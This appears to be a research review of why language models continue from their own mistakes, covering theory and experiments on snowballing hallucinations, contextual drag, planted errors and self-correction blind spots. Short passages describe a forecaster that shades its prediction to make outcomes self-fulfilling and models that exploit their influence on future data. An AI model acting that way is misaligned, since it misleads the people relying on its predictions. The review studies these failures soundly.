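*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked who wrote a research paper. The model lacks the answer and guesses "Maxwell". The guess becomes part of the prefix, and the model continues as though Maxwell were the author. Suppose that two authors seemed equally likely, and that people who name an author in such texts are right 95% of the time. If the model conditions on its guess as if a person had written it, Maxwell's probability rises from 50% to 95%, although the guess added no information about who wrote the paper.

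The model's first guess may already sound too sure. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* points out that imitating a human demonstrator makes a model overconfident when the demonstrator knows more than it does, and underconfident when the demonstrator knows less. For example, people who state a paper's author without hedging have usually seen the title page, so a model that imitates them may name an author just as confidently without knowing who wrote the paper.

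In conversation, the user's replies correspond to the box's contents. Ortega and colleagues consider a text in which a person writes the first and third words and the model writes the second. They show that a correct prediction of the fourth word treats the person's words as evidence about hidden facts, but not the model's own word. The model's word stays in the prefix, and later text can still refer to it. But when a model writes a long answer without interruption, no outside text arrives after the prompt to contradict an early guess.

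On this argument, the error arises because the model treats its own words like other people's, not because it gives its own words extra weight. A false sentence that an experimenter inserts should therefore mislead the model as much as one it wrote itself, provided the sentence looks as if an informed person wrote it. If a model could recognise its own text, which a later section examines, it could in principle learn a separate rule for it. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word the model generates and the same word from another source as entirely different symbols.

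The result for the box game is exact, but applying it to language models is a conjecture. The mathematics assumes a predictor that matches the training data perfectly and applies Bayes' rule without error. It also doesn't cover calculation. The value of 3 × 17 can be calculated and so is not a hidden fact, but a limited network may treat a wrong "41" in the text as if a more careful writer had worked it out. Experiments in the next section show that models do continue from mistakes in their context, but a model that simply performs worse after an error might produce some of the same results.

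### Expecting later moves to be bad

Douglas and colleagues found a related failure, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. Here the hidden fact is who will make the later moves. A model trained on many players' games learns how games usually turn out after a given opening move, so it can avoid a good opening because most players play badly after it.

Their example is a game of three rounds, in each of which the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. The best plan is to play diamonds throughout. Suppose the training data come from players who choose at random. After an opening diamond they win a quarter of the time, because both later cards must also be diamonds. After an opening heart they win half the time. To get good play from the model, the program asks which card a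 winner would have opened with:

P(diamond | win) = (1/2 · 1/4) / (1/2 · 1/4 + 1/2 · 1/2) = 1/3

P(heart | win) = 2/3

These statements are correct about the players in the data, but they are a poor guide to choosing a card, because a model that began with a diamond would always go on to complete the three diamonds. It wins two out of three games but could win all of them.

Incoherence makes a model avoid plans that need several good steps in a row. This is a separate problem from self-delusion, which makes a model rely too much on a guess. Incoherence can therefore make a model trained on other people's text a poor agent, even if it predicts that text perfectly, but it does not explain why a model would stick to its own mistakes.

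### Retraining on the model's own actions

Douglas and colleagues prove that both failures disappear when the model trains on the results of its own play. In the card game, the model plays as above, retrains on the games it wins, and repeats the process. It now always wins when it opens with a diamond and still wins half the time when it opens with a heart, so each round doubles the odds of opening with a diamond. That probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, and approaches 1.

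The general theorem covers games with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and a single win-or-lose result at the end. The initial model must also give every action a nonzero probability, because retraining on past play cannot introduce an action that never occurs. Under these conditions, the model converges to optimal play. The proof relies on a fixed score to determine which games count as wins but doesn't require that score to be correct, so a model trained with a mistaken score would also converge to whatever that score favours.

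Self-delusion can disappear faster, after one round of training, if the model plays the box game many times and trains on the records. Half its choices lead to a frog, so it learns that P(prize | a) = 1/2. This works only if the results come from the boxes. If the model wrote the results too, every record would end with a prize, because that is what it predicts. The records would look exactly like the expert's, and training on them would change nothing. Ortega and colleagues make the same point about language, writing that a model that learns again from a web full of its own text "will only confirm the model's biases".

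The proof by Douglas and colleagues requires someone to randomise the hidden fact independently of the model's action, carry out the action, and record what actually follows. A test suite that runs the model's code can do this, but a majority vote among the model's own answers cannot, because it includes no response from outside the model. The proof also assumes that the model's own records replace the expert's. If the training data mixed the two equally and the model could not tell them apart, it would learn a probability of 3/4, which is wrong for both sets of records.

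Researchers tested the idea on small transformers. In one game, the player flips 15 switches, one per turn, until they match the secret code that opens a lock. Ten digits of the code never change, and the other five are random. The experts in the training records know the whole code, so the model learned that whatever an expert does to the last switches opens the lock. The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, which they labelled as failures when the lock stayed shut.

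| Padlock model | Self-delusion measure | Codes found |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert play | 1.3863 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own attempts | 0.1773 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not reported | 0.05% |

The measure is the KL divergence between the model's forecast that the lock will open and the true probabilities. A forecaster that was certain of an event with a true probability of 1/4 would score 1.3863, the natural logarithm of 4. Retraining removed most of this overconfidence but barely improved the success rate, because the model learned that it was guessing and did not learn the code.

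Douglas and colleagues studied incoherence using tic-tac-toe and a Decision Transformer, a model that reads a desired result and then generates moves that fit it. They trained it on all 255,168 possible games, asked it to win against an opponent that moved at random, and twice retrained it on 10,000 of its own games. With a win counting 1 and a draw 0.5, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83. Its score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it moved first in all the retraining games. But measured incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63. The theorem guarantees a decline only in the limit, so this result does not contradict it, but the gain in score can't confidently be attributed to greater coherence. Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models.

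### Retraining with an expert's answers

Ortega and colleagues' remedy requires an expert during training. The model predicts the expert's next action and then takes one of its own, which becomes part of the history. The expert states what it would have done at that point, and the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to that action. They call this counterfactual teaching and prove that an ideal model trained this way learns the do calculation for its own past actions. As in DAgger, the prefix comes from the learner and the target from the expert. But DAgger matters less as the learner's predictions approach the expert's, while counterfactual teaching addresses a problem that remains even then, because a hidden fact misleads even a perfect predictor.

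Recordings alone cannot replace the expert. If the recorded expert opened box 2 and the model opens box 1, the recording does not show what the model would have found. Another recording that begins with box 1 would not help, because the prize was somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues left the question of how to learn from recordings alone unsolved. Scheduled sampling has the same problem, because its reference tokens continue a text that does not contain the model's word.

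Training can also fail when an expert teacher relies on information the student doesn't have. In a proof in *PAST* (2026), a student writes a string of T binary digits and passes if they are all the same. At the start it picks each digit at random, so for ten digits it passes about 0.2% of the time. The teacher knows what the last digit of the student's string will be and recommends that digit at every position. If the teacher wrote the string itself, it would pass every time. But the student can't see the last digit in advance, so for the student the recommendation is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and training changes nothing. Teacher forcing on strings the teacher wrote would have worked, because the student would have learned to copy the previous digit, and this task, like the detective's coat, rewards agreement with one's own text. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, Robert and Qader (2026)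 review a current training method in which the teacher is the same model, shown the reference solution. They warn that the student may come to rely on information it won't have in use.

### Whether training rewards predictable text

Self-delusion needs no incentive, because it follows from predicting other people's text well. A separate worry is that training might reward a model for writing text that is easy to continue, such as text that repeats or agrees with itself. Teacher forcing offers no such reward as long as the model's outputs stay out of the corpus. (The loss on later words does train the network to prepare for them while it processes earlier ones, so the model may plan ahead, but it cannot change which words come next.)

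Whether a model learns to exploit its influence over its own data depends on the training method. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test in which models predicted two random quantities, and a wrong forecast of one made the other easier to predict at the next step. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but they often did when the researchers added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst of several models with copies of the best.

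A forecast about a bank run illustrates the difference. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, customers react to a published forecast p, and the real probability of a run becomes

p − 1.5 · (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes itself true. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, prove that gradient steps that treat the resulting probability as a constant converge to such a self-fulfilling forecast if they start close enough to it and the world does not react too strongly to the forecast. Here they would settle at 10% or 90%, depending on the starting point. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster that also took its own influence into account would do best to forecast about 97%, which would lead to a real probability of about 94%.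 It would give a slightly false forecast to make the outcome more predictable.

If a language model trains only on unfiltered samples from its current version, every model is self-fulfilling in this sense. The average update is zero, and only chance variation in the samples changes the model. Plain retraining therefore does not, on average, push a model towards more predictable text. A developer who trained many models on their own output and kept the one with the lowest loss might favour more predictable text, though this extrapolates from toy problems. Treutlein and Hudson also caution that a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewards.

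Reinforcement learning scores the whole answer, so by design it adjusts the probability of early words according to what the model writes after them. Training can favour a sentence that points out a mistake if the score is based on a known answer, but if the score measures agreement with the model's other answers, training can favour whatever leads most reliably to the usual answer, including a mistake that the model makes every time.

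## Experiments that put errors into the context

A simple way to test how a mistake affects a model is to give the same model the same question with two prefixes, one with the mistake and one without, and compare the next answers. In the bottle sum, one prefix might contain "3 × 17 is 51" and the other "3 × 17 is 41". After the wrong prefix, a model that writes 41 + 9 = 50 has continued from the mistake, one that writes 41 + 9 = 47 has become worse at adding, and one that corrects the product and writes 60 has recovered. Both 50 and 47 are wrong, so accuracy alone can't distinguish agreement with an error from a general decline.

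### Fluent text and false claims

He and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2019 and published it in 2021 as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles by teacher forcing, then gave it the first 20 words of an article followed by 20 to 100 more. Those extra words came either from the real article or from the model itself. The model wrote the next 20 words, and the researchers computed

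ratio = quality after a reference prefix / quality after an own prefix

A ratio of 1.01 means the reference prefix made the continuation 1% better. On five automatic measures of quality and variety, the ratio ranged from 0.998 to 1.010 and hardly grew with the length of the prefix. Paid raters scored the continuations from 0 to 5, giving an average of 3.61 after 60 words of a real article and 3.59 after 60 words by the model.

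Damaged prefixes reduced quality more. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of a real prefix, quality was 5.9% higher after the intact prefix than after the shuffled one at 20 words, and 11.2% higher at 100. But if the model kept writing after the shuffled words, its text improved as it got further from them. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it stops small errors from building up. They also argued that teacher forcing is unlikely to produce a model that keeps writing the prefixes it handles worst, because the openings most common in the training text are the ones the model learns to continue best and also writes most often.

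These measures assess wording rather than truth. In one printed example, the model continues its own prefix in a biography of Air Vice Marshal Frank Headlam, making him chief flying instructor "at Moth City" and having him fly Japanese Zero fighters. As He and colleagues point out, a model whose output did not depend on its prefix would pass their test. Their prefixes were also short, at most 100 words after the prompt, whereas Arora and colleagues found errors accumulating in texts of up to 512 tokens. Self-recovery therefore means that a model returns to fluent text after a garbled passage, which does not show that it would also recover from a fluent but false statement.

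For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections, and put them to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Both models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then justified the answer. ChatGPT was wrong on 60.13% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83.40%. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the false explanation that 13 × 745 = 9677.

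The researchers then asked the models about the false claims in a new session, without their earlier answers in the context. ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own false claims, and GPT-4 rejected 87.03%. For example, GPT-4 answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Zhang and colleagues called this pattern snowballing, in which an early mistake leads a model to make further false claims that it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

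The theory of self-delusion predicts this pattern. A person who writes that a number is not prime usually knows a factor, so a factorisation is a likely continuation even when the "No" was the model's own guess. However, the new session changed the question as well as the prefix, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also tested only false claims, so a model that rejected every claim would have scored 100%.

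Error rates fell to 9.40% for ChatGPT and 3.87% for GPT-4 when the added instruction "Let's think step by step" led the models to reason before answering. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining mistakes, 55 still included a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown it separately. Reasoning first prevented most of the initial mistakes but did little to help GPT-4 recover once it had made one. Zhang and colleagues named exposure bias as the likely cause, but they could not test this because they could not retrain either model.

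### A running sum with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task so simple that neither knowledge nor planning could explain a failure. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its number to a running total:

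Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + value of the word at turn t, with S₀ = 0

If "apple" is worth 12 and "chair" −5, the correct totals after these two words are 12 and 7.

Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first total right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of keeping the total right for 15 turns. For a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would fall to 50% only after about 69 turns. The tested models did worse because their accuracy per turn declined as the task went on.

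None of that decline comes from the model carrying a wrong total forward, because each update is scored against the model's own previous total. If the model wrote 20 after "apple" and then 15 after "chair", the second answer counts as correct even if 20 was wrong, because 20 − 5 = 15. A model that made one early mistake and then updated correctly from it would be marked wrong on only one turn.

The two remaining explanations for the models' decline were that the context had become longer and that it contained their own wrong answers. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If the history contained no errors, any decline since the first turn had to come from length. Adding errors did not change the length, so any further decline had to come from the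 errors.

Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues called this further drop self-conditioning. Length affected larger models less. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still fell as the planted error rate rose.

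In the formula q · (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹, c measures how much earlier errors raise the chance of new ones. These results show that c is above zero for models that answer directly, which partly answers a question the theory left open. They don't give the value of c, because the experiment sets the share of wrong answers in the history instead of adding errors one at a time.

The accuracy lost at turn 100 consists of new errors, because the scoring rule accepts an answer that follows from a wrong total. Self-conditioning in this task is therefore also different from agreement with a particular mistake. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong sums provides examples of bad arithmetic, which make more bad arithmetic likely. On this account, the hidden fact the model infers from its prefix is how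 careful the writer is. This would also explain why size doesn't help, since larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context.

Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect in models that answered directly. Asking these models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, and neither did prompting them to write out their steps. But Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on write a long reasoning trace before each answer, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong.

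Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. Alternatively, the models may have worked out each turn independently because the program removed earlier reasoning traces from the context. The traces the researchers inspected never referred back to previous answers, which fits the second explanation.

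### Wrong drafts of the same problem

Many systems prompt a model to check and improve a previous attempt at a problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how wrong attempts affect 11 models, all of which reason at length before answering. The eight tasks were four mathematics competitions, two sets of general questions, a test of reasoning about code, and the number puzzle Game of 24. The researchers ran the commercial models only on the competitions.

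For each task, they chose three open models that did well and collected their correct and incorrect solutions. They kept only problems for which these models had produced at least two of each, so the problems were hard but solvable. Each of the 11 models then solved the problems from scratch, with one wrong solution in the prompt, and with two. The prompt told the model to verify every draft before writing its own solution. The results on the hard subset of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) were:

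| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.75% | 98.75% | 95.00% |
| GPT-5 | 88.75% | 88.13% | 86.25% |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.75% | 67.50% | 63.13% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.25% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.00% | 41.25% | 30.00% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.88% | 17.50% | 21.25% |

This subset has only 10 problems, and each model answered each one 16 times. With one wrong draft in the context, GPT-5's correct answers fell from 142 to 141 out of 160, while GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 83 to 28. GPT-5's accuracy fell more on the 2025 examination, from 87.50% to 81.73% with one wrong draft. Most open models lost 10 to 20 points on the competitions. Some weak models were exceptions on hard problems. DeepSeek's distilled Llama-8B rose from 5.08% to 7.42% on one competition, perhaps because it had little accuracy to lose.

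Correct drafts generally improved performance, so a long prompt alone doesn't explain the losses. Cheng and colleagues therefore used Game of 24 to look at how the wrong drafts changed the solutions. In this game, the player must make 24 from four numbers by ordinary arithmetic, using each number once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. The tree edit distance between two attempts is the smallest number of changes, such as replacing, adding or removing a number or operation, that turns one tree into the other.

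For example, a wrong draft for the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6 might be (6 × 4) + (3 − 2) = 25. Changing the plus sign to a multiplication sign gives (6 × 4) × (3 − 2) = 24, a correct solution at a distance of 1 from the draft. Another correct solution, (2 × 6) + (3 × 4), is several changes away. The distance measures how much of the draft's structure a solution keeps, whether or not the solution is correct.

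Models wrote solutions closer to a wrong draft when they had seen it than when they started from scratch. Accuracy on the puzzle also fell, from 78.30% to 41.61% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 76.29% to 32.92% for Qwen3-8B. Cheng and colleagues call the whole effect contextual drag. Unlike the running-sum test, this one shows models reusing the structure of a particular mistaken attempt.

A model might reuse a wrong draft because it fails to detect the error. To test this, the researchers told the models that the draft was incorrect and warned them not to copy its answer. Accuracy still dropped on most tasks (the general-knowledge test MMLU was an exception), and the puzzle solutions stayed closer to the wrong draft.

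They also picked out the runs in which the model had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In those runs the two Nemotron models partly recovered, and sometimes did better than without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B got 28.5% right on the 2024 AIME subset, compared with 51.88% when it had no draft. A model is more likely to spot the error in an easier problem, so selecting these runs should have made the recovery look better than it was. So a model can follow the pattern of a solution it has just rejected. Self-delusion doesn't easily account for this, because the model has explicit evidence against the draft.

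Contextual drag can make repeated revision worse than not revising. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B answer a problem and then repeatedly answer it again, each time reading its previous answer as a draft. Its accuracy declined over the rounds. When the model instead answered each problem many times independently, the accuracy of its majority vote rose with the number of answers. Correct answers can outnumber scattered mistakes in a vote, but in a chain of revisions each mistake becomes part of the prefix for the next attempt.

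Cleaning up the drafts first helped, but not on every benchmark. One method had the model outline a strategy without seeing the draft, then keep only the draft's steps that were correct and useful for that strategy. On the science questions of GPQA, this raised GPT-OSS-20B from 16.86% with the raw draft to 43.70%, close to the 46.97% it achieved with no draft. On the 2025 Harvard–MIT competition, the same method left it about 13 points below its score with no draft. The model judges for itself which steps are correct and can be wrong, and the method at least doubles the computation.

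### Why thinking helped in one test but not the other

In the running-sum experiment, thinking removed the effect of earlier errors. In the draft experiment, all the models could think at length, but most still lost accuracy. Differences between model families can't fully explain the different results, because both experiments included Qwen3 models.

The tasks differ in how the model uses the earlier text. In the running sum, a model can ignore the answers from earlier turns and get the new total by adding up all the words named so far. The Qwen3 traces did not mention earlier answers, which suggests that something like this happened. A draft, however, is an attempt at the same problem the model has to solve, and the prompt instructs the model to check it. The model must therefore work through the wrong reasoning before it starts its own, so its trace also contains the draft's ideas.

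On this reading, which is inferred from two separate studies, a reasoning trace protects a model when the model can use it to start afresh, and protects it less when the trace begins with the error. A direct test would be to instruct a thinking model to check all its earlier totals in the running-sum task, or to give the model a wrong draft that it may ignore. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro can check a wrong draft with little harm, so the instruction to verify does not by itself make the loss inevitable.

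### Repeating a planted answer

Multiple-choice questions make it easy to see whether a model adopts the planted mistake or makes a new one. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) used them in a study of ten models and ten tasks. In one condition, the user suggested a wrong answer. In another, the conversation already contained the same question several times, each time with the same wrong answer from the assistant, and the user asked it again without commenting on the mistake.

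Averaged over six sets of questions, three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their performance after one planted mistake, and 24% to 62% after five copies of it. Larger models were affected too. On 43 problems about shapes, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost an average of 37% after mistakes in the assistant's earlier turns. They also lost 36% on a coding test, but that test included only problems that each model had failed at its first attempt, so the result is weak evidence about problems they usually solve.

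The researchers then counted how many of the models' wrong answers matched the planted one, which they had chosen at random from each GPQA question's three wrong options. If a model was unaffected by the planted answer and chose evenly among the three, about a third of its wrong answers would match. For Qwen2.5-7B the share was 67% after two copies of the mistake, 83% after five and 90% after ten. The corresponding shares for Gemma2-2B were 45%, 94% and 98%. These models were clearly adopting the planted mistake, which was not necessarily one they would have made unprompted.

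The planted answer also made the models' samples more alike. Entropy, the usual measure of spread, is 2 bits when four answers are equally likely and 0 when a model always gives the same one. Over 50 samples per question, the entropy of Gemma2-9B's answers averaged 0.864 bits without a planted answer, 0.196 after five copies and 0 after ten. Planting a correct answer narrowed the spread too. Agreement among samples can therefore rise because they share a prefix, whether or not the answer is right.

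Nam and colleagues expected that models with a mistake in their context would still get the questions they could normally answer right. But they found only a weak correlation between accuracy before and after adding the mistake. A model could reliably solve a problem without the mistake and still get it wrong with the mistake in its context.

The repeated conversation is unusual, and copying is a sensible prediction there, because in almost any text where the same question has received the same answer five times, the sixth answer will be the same. The results with ten copies therefore measure how strongly models continue a pattern, and they probably exaggerate how far a single mistake in an ordinary conversation would mislead them. The results with one mistake are a better guide to that, and they already showed substantial losses.

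### Errors in an agent's record and errors in the world

In the running sum, deleting or correcting errors in the context remedies any harm they do, because the task consists only of text. An AI agent that books a flight or edits a database also changes something outside the text, and rewriting its history doesn't undo that change. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the history while keeping the environment's state fixed. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the simulated environment, and let another model continue from that state with different versions of the history.

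In one set of tasks, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly plan, using tools to look up what belongs in each slot. The experiment started from 319 moments at which an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each one and were scored on the share of the next few unfinished slots that ended up correct. These slots usually included the one with the error.

With the original history, they got 50.1% of those slots right. A note that named the error and gave the correct value raised this to 65.8%, while a note of the same length with no useful content left it at 50.6%. In the last condition, the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, though the grid still held the wrong one. The score was then 43.7%, lower than when the history showed the error.

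The falsified history replaced the error with the correct value, so it should have helped if seeing an error were the main problem. Pakhomov and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the history as a list of remaining work and so skip a slot marked as finished. But more of the loss came from other slots than from the falsified one, and they have no explanation for that. The truthful note pointed out the error and also gave the answer, and about three quarters of its benefit came from the slot it named.

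The other set of tasks involved everyday applications with a database. The researchers stopped the agent just after it changed the database, then either kept or reversed the change. Independently of that choice, they showed the next model a message that the change had succeeded or failed. In each row of the table, one message is true and the other false. The figures are the share of whole tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 completed.

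| State of the database | Message reports success | Message reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change absent | 28.5% | 45.4% |
| Change present | 48.8% | 38.5% |

The same message of success lowered the completion rate by 17 points when it was false and raised it by 10 when it was true. In tasks where the change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of its runs after a false report of failure, compared with 4% after a true report of success. Only the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed, which may account for part of this difference. In six of eight models, the effect of the message clearly depended on the state of the database.

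These results limit what we can conclude from self-conditioning and contextual drag. A recorded error can mislead a model, but the model can also use it to see that something needs repair. Pakhomov and colleagues note that earlier tests of self-conditioning used invented histories with no environment behind them, so they could not separate these two effects. Deleting a wrong draft of a proof loses little, but a wrong payment still needs to be corrected after its record is deleted.

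### What changing the prefix cannot show about training

Several of these studies attribute their results to training on mostly correct text. Zhang and colleagues cite exposure bias, and Sinha and colleagues point to how much of training consists of predicting the most likely next token. Cheng and colleagues trace models' reliance on coherent context to pretraining on structured, high-quality text. All three explanations are plausible, but these experiments can't test them because they vary the prefix, not the training.

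Comparisons between existing models don't isolate the effect of training either. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-7B responded very differently after recognising a wrong draft, but they differ in design and training data as well as in how they learned to reason. The comparison between Qwen3 with and without thinking is better controlled, since the same model can run in either mode. If the same trained network conditions on its errors in one mode but not the other, its training alone doesn't determine whether it does so. The thinking traces may help because reinforcement learning taught the network to write useful ones, or for reasons that have little to do with how it learned to write them.

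Cheng et al. and Nam et al. both reduced the harm by training models on prompts that contained wrong answers. Training can therefore weaken the tendency, but these results don't show that a lack of such prompts caused it, because training can also suppress a tendency that arose for another reason.

These experiments also do not show that a model gives special weight to its own words. Sinha and colleagues generated the wrong totals artificially, most of the models in the draft experiment read solutions by other models, and Nam and colleagues picked wrong options at random. Errors did harm even when the model had not written them, though authorship might still change the strength of the effect.

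## Experiments that compare a model's own text with other authors' text

A model may follow its own mistakes more readily than someone else's. If the self-delusion argument is right, there should be no such difference, because a model would treat its own words the same way as anyone else's.

A text can be a model's own in two senses. The model may have written it, in which case the wording is close to what the model would have predicted. Or the text may be presented as the model's, by appearing in the assistant's turn or being described as "your answer". An experimenter can separate the two by pasting a false sum written by someone else into the assistant's turn, or by telling a model that someone else wrote its essay.

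### Entropy on a model's own answers

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested real authorship by measuring how sure models are of the next token when they read different authors' text. Their measure is the entropy of the model's prediction at each token:

H = −Σ p(w) · log p(w)

The sum is over every token w that could come next, and entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. In the "So long and thanks for" example, the four probabilities give an entropy of 1.21 nats. If the model gave "all" a probability of 0.97 and each of the other words 0.01, the entropy would be 0.17 nats.

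Five instruct models, which are trained further to answer users, each answered the same 20 open questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers and had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. One model writing more predictable prose would not explain this, because all five models would then have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The pattern held when the prompt made all the models write as pirates or as scientists.

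G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy on its own text is a quarter to a third of its entropy on other text. This ratio cannot hold at every model size, because models with about 2 billion parameters showed essentially no gap between their own answers and other models' answers. The gap grew with size, reaching 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion parameters.

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B, which has had no assistant training, had nearly the same entropy on all five sets of answers. This doesn't quite test a model on its own text, because the base model had generated none of the answers. OLMo-3 32B provides a better test because checkpoints are available from successive training stages, and each was given answers it had generated itself.

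### The stage of training that produces the gap

After base training, OLMo-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, which is teacher forcing on reference answers. It then went through DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and finally reinforcement learning with an outside check. G. and Lindsey compared each checkpoint's entropy on its own answers with its entropy on the five other models' answers. They placed the text in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn, or outside any chat format.

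| Checkpoint | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No gap | No gap |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower entropy than on others' text | Higher entropy than on others' text |
| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest widening |

The gap appeared at supervised fine-tuning, where the prefixes and the targets both came from the reference answers. Reinforcement learning, the only stage in which the model trained on text it was currently generating, widened the existing gap. The gap is therefore hard to explain simply by the model's training on its own text. The base model's result also fits poorly with the opposite explanation, that training on other authors' text causes the gap, because long teacher forcing on general text had produced no special response to the model's own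 words.

G. and Lindsey suggest that the choice of training data matters more than who wrote it, or that training only on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident there. The evidence comes from one model and one order of training stages, so it does not show what reinforcement learning would have done without the earlier fine-tuning. The answers also changed between checkpoints, so a wider gap may reflect more predictable answers as well as a change in how the model processes them.

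### How surprise affects confidence

A model could show this gap without identifying the author, just by tracking how well it predicted each token. The surprise of a token is S = −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. When a model samples from its own unaltered probabilities, the average surprise equals the entropy. Another author's text usually has a higher average surprise.

To test whether surprise matters, G. and Lindsey kept a context fixed, appended a single token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They repeated this with likelier and less likely tokens. The change in entropy roughly followed a straight line:

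ΔH / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

If a were 0.2 (an illustrative value) and β were 0, appending "all" in the four-word example would lower the next entropy by about 6%, while appending the less likely "that" would raise it by about 22%.

The slope a was similar in the base and instruct models, so it alone doesn't explain why the own-text gap appears only after further training. The constant β was near zero on web text for both models, but strongly negative for the instruct model in a chat, where entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. The chat measurements all came from the very start of an answer, so β may partly reflect how quickly the first word of an answer limits the likely choices for the next few.

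To test whether surprise causes the change in confidence, G. and Lindsey located patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to different levels of surprise. Pushing the activity towards a low-surprise pattern lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing it towards a high-surprise pattern raised the entropy. Pushing it towards patterns for entropy itself had almost no effect. Surprise is thus at least one cause of the change, though they don't claim to have found the full mechanism.

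Another of their experiments suggests that how well a text fits what the model was about to write matters more than who wrote it. They took the first few words of a model's answer to a request about haggis and started its answer to "Think of a food" with them. The model had written the words in both cases, but the instruct model's later entropy was higher after the general request, for which it would probably have chosen another food. The same happened with all seven other topics. The base model showed the opposite effect.

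When asked, models can also report that someone else wrote the start of their answer. Llama-3.1-70B often detected this after being told that researchers might have done it. The detection relied on a comparison with what the model had stored while reading the question, not on the surprise patterns. Reporting that a text is not its own is therefore a different ability from being more confident on its own text.

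### The same mistake in the user's turn and the model's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested attribution. He put the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own turn, and counted how often the model still reached the right final answer. In one example the question is 1 + 1 and the planted answer is 3. The model corrected the 3 when it came from the user, but when the 3 was in its own turn, it simply ended the turn. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

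1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. The table gives average accuracy on three sets of questions. GPT-4.1 inserted the errors in the grade-school problems, while the errors in the harder problems came from real solutions by language models.

| Where the error appears | Trivial questions | Grade-school problems | Harder problems |
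|---|---|---|---|
| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, followed by "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models could evidently correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. This may be partly because of where the error falls. A model's turn usually ends once it contains a complete answer, and adding "Wait" makes it unlikely to end there.

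Tsui attributes this effect to conversational role, not authorship, because the tested models had not written the errors. He also tested three small models on real mistakes that they had made and left uncorrected. When these mistakes were presented as the user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The 64.5% figure therefore does not measure the share of a model's real mistakes that a change of label would fix. Moving an error out of the model's turn also does not always make it harmless, since the drafts in the contextual-drag experiments came from selected other models and still did damage.

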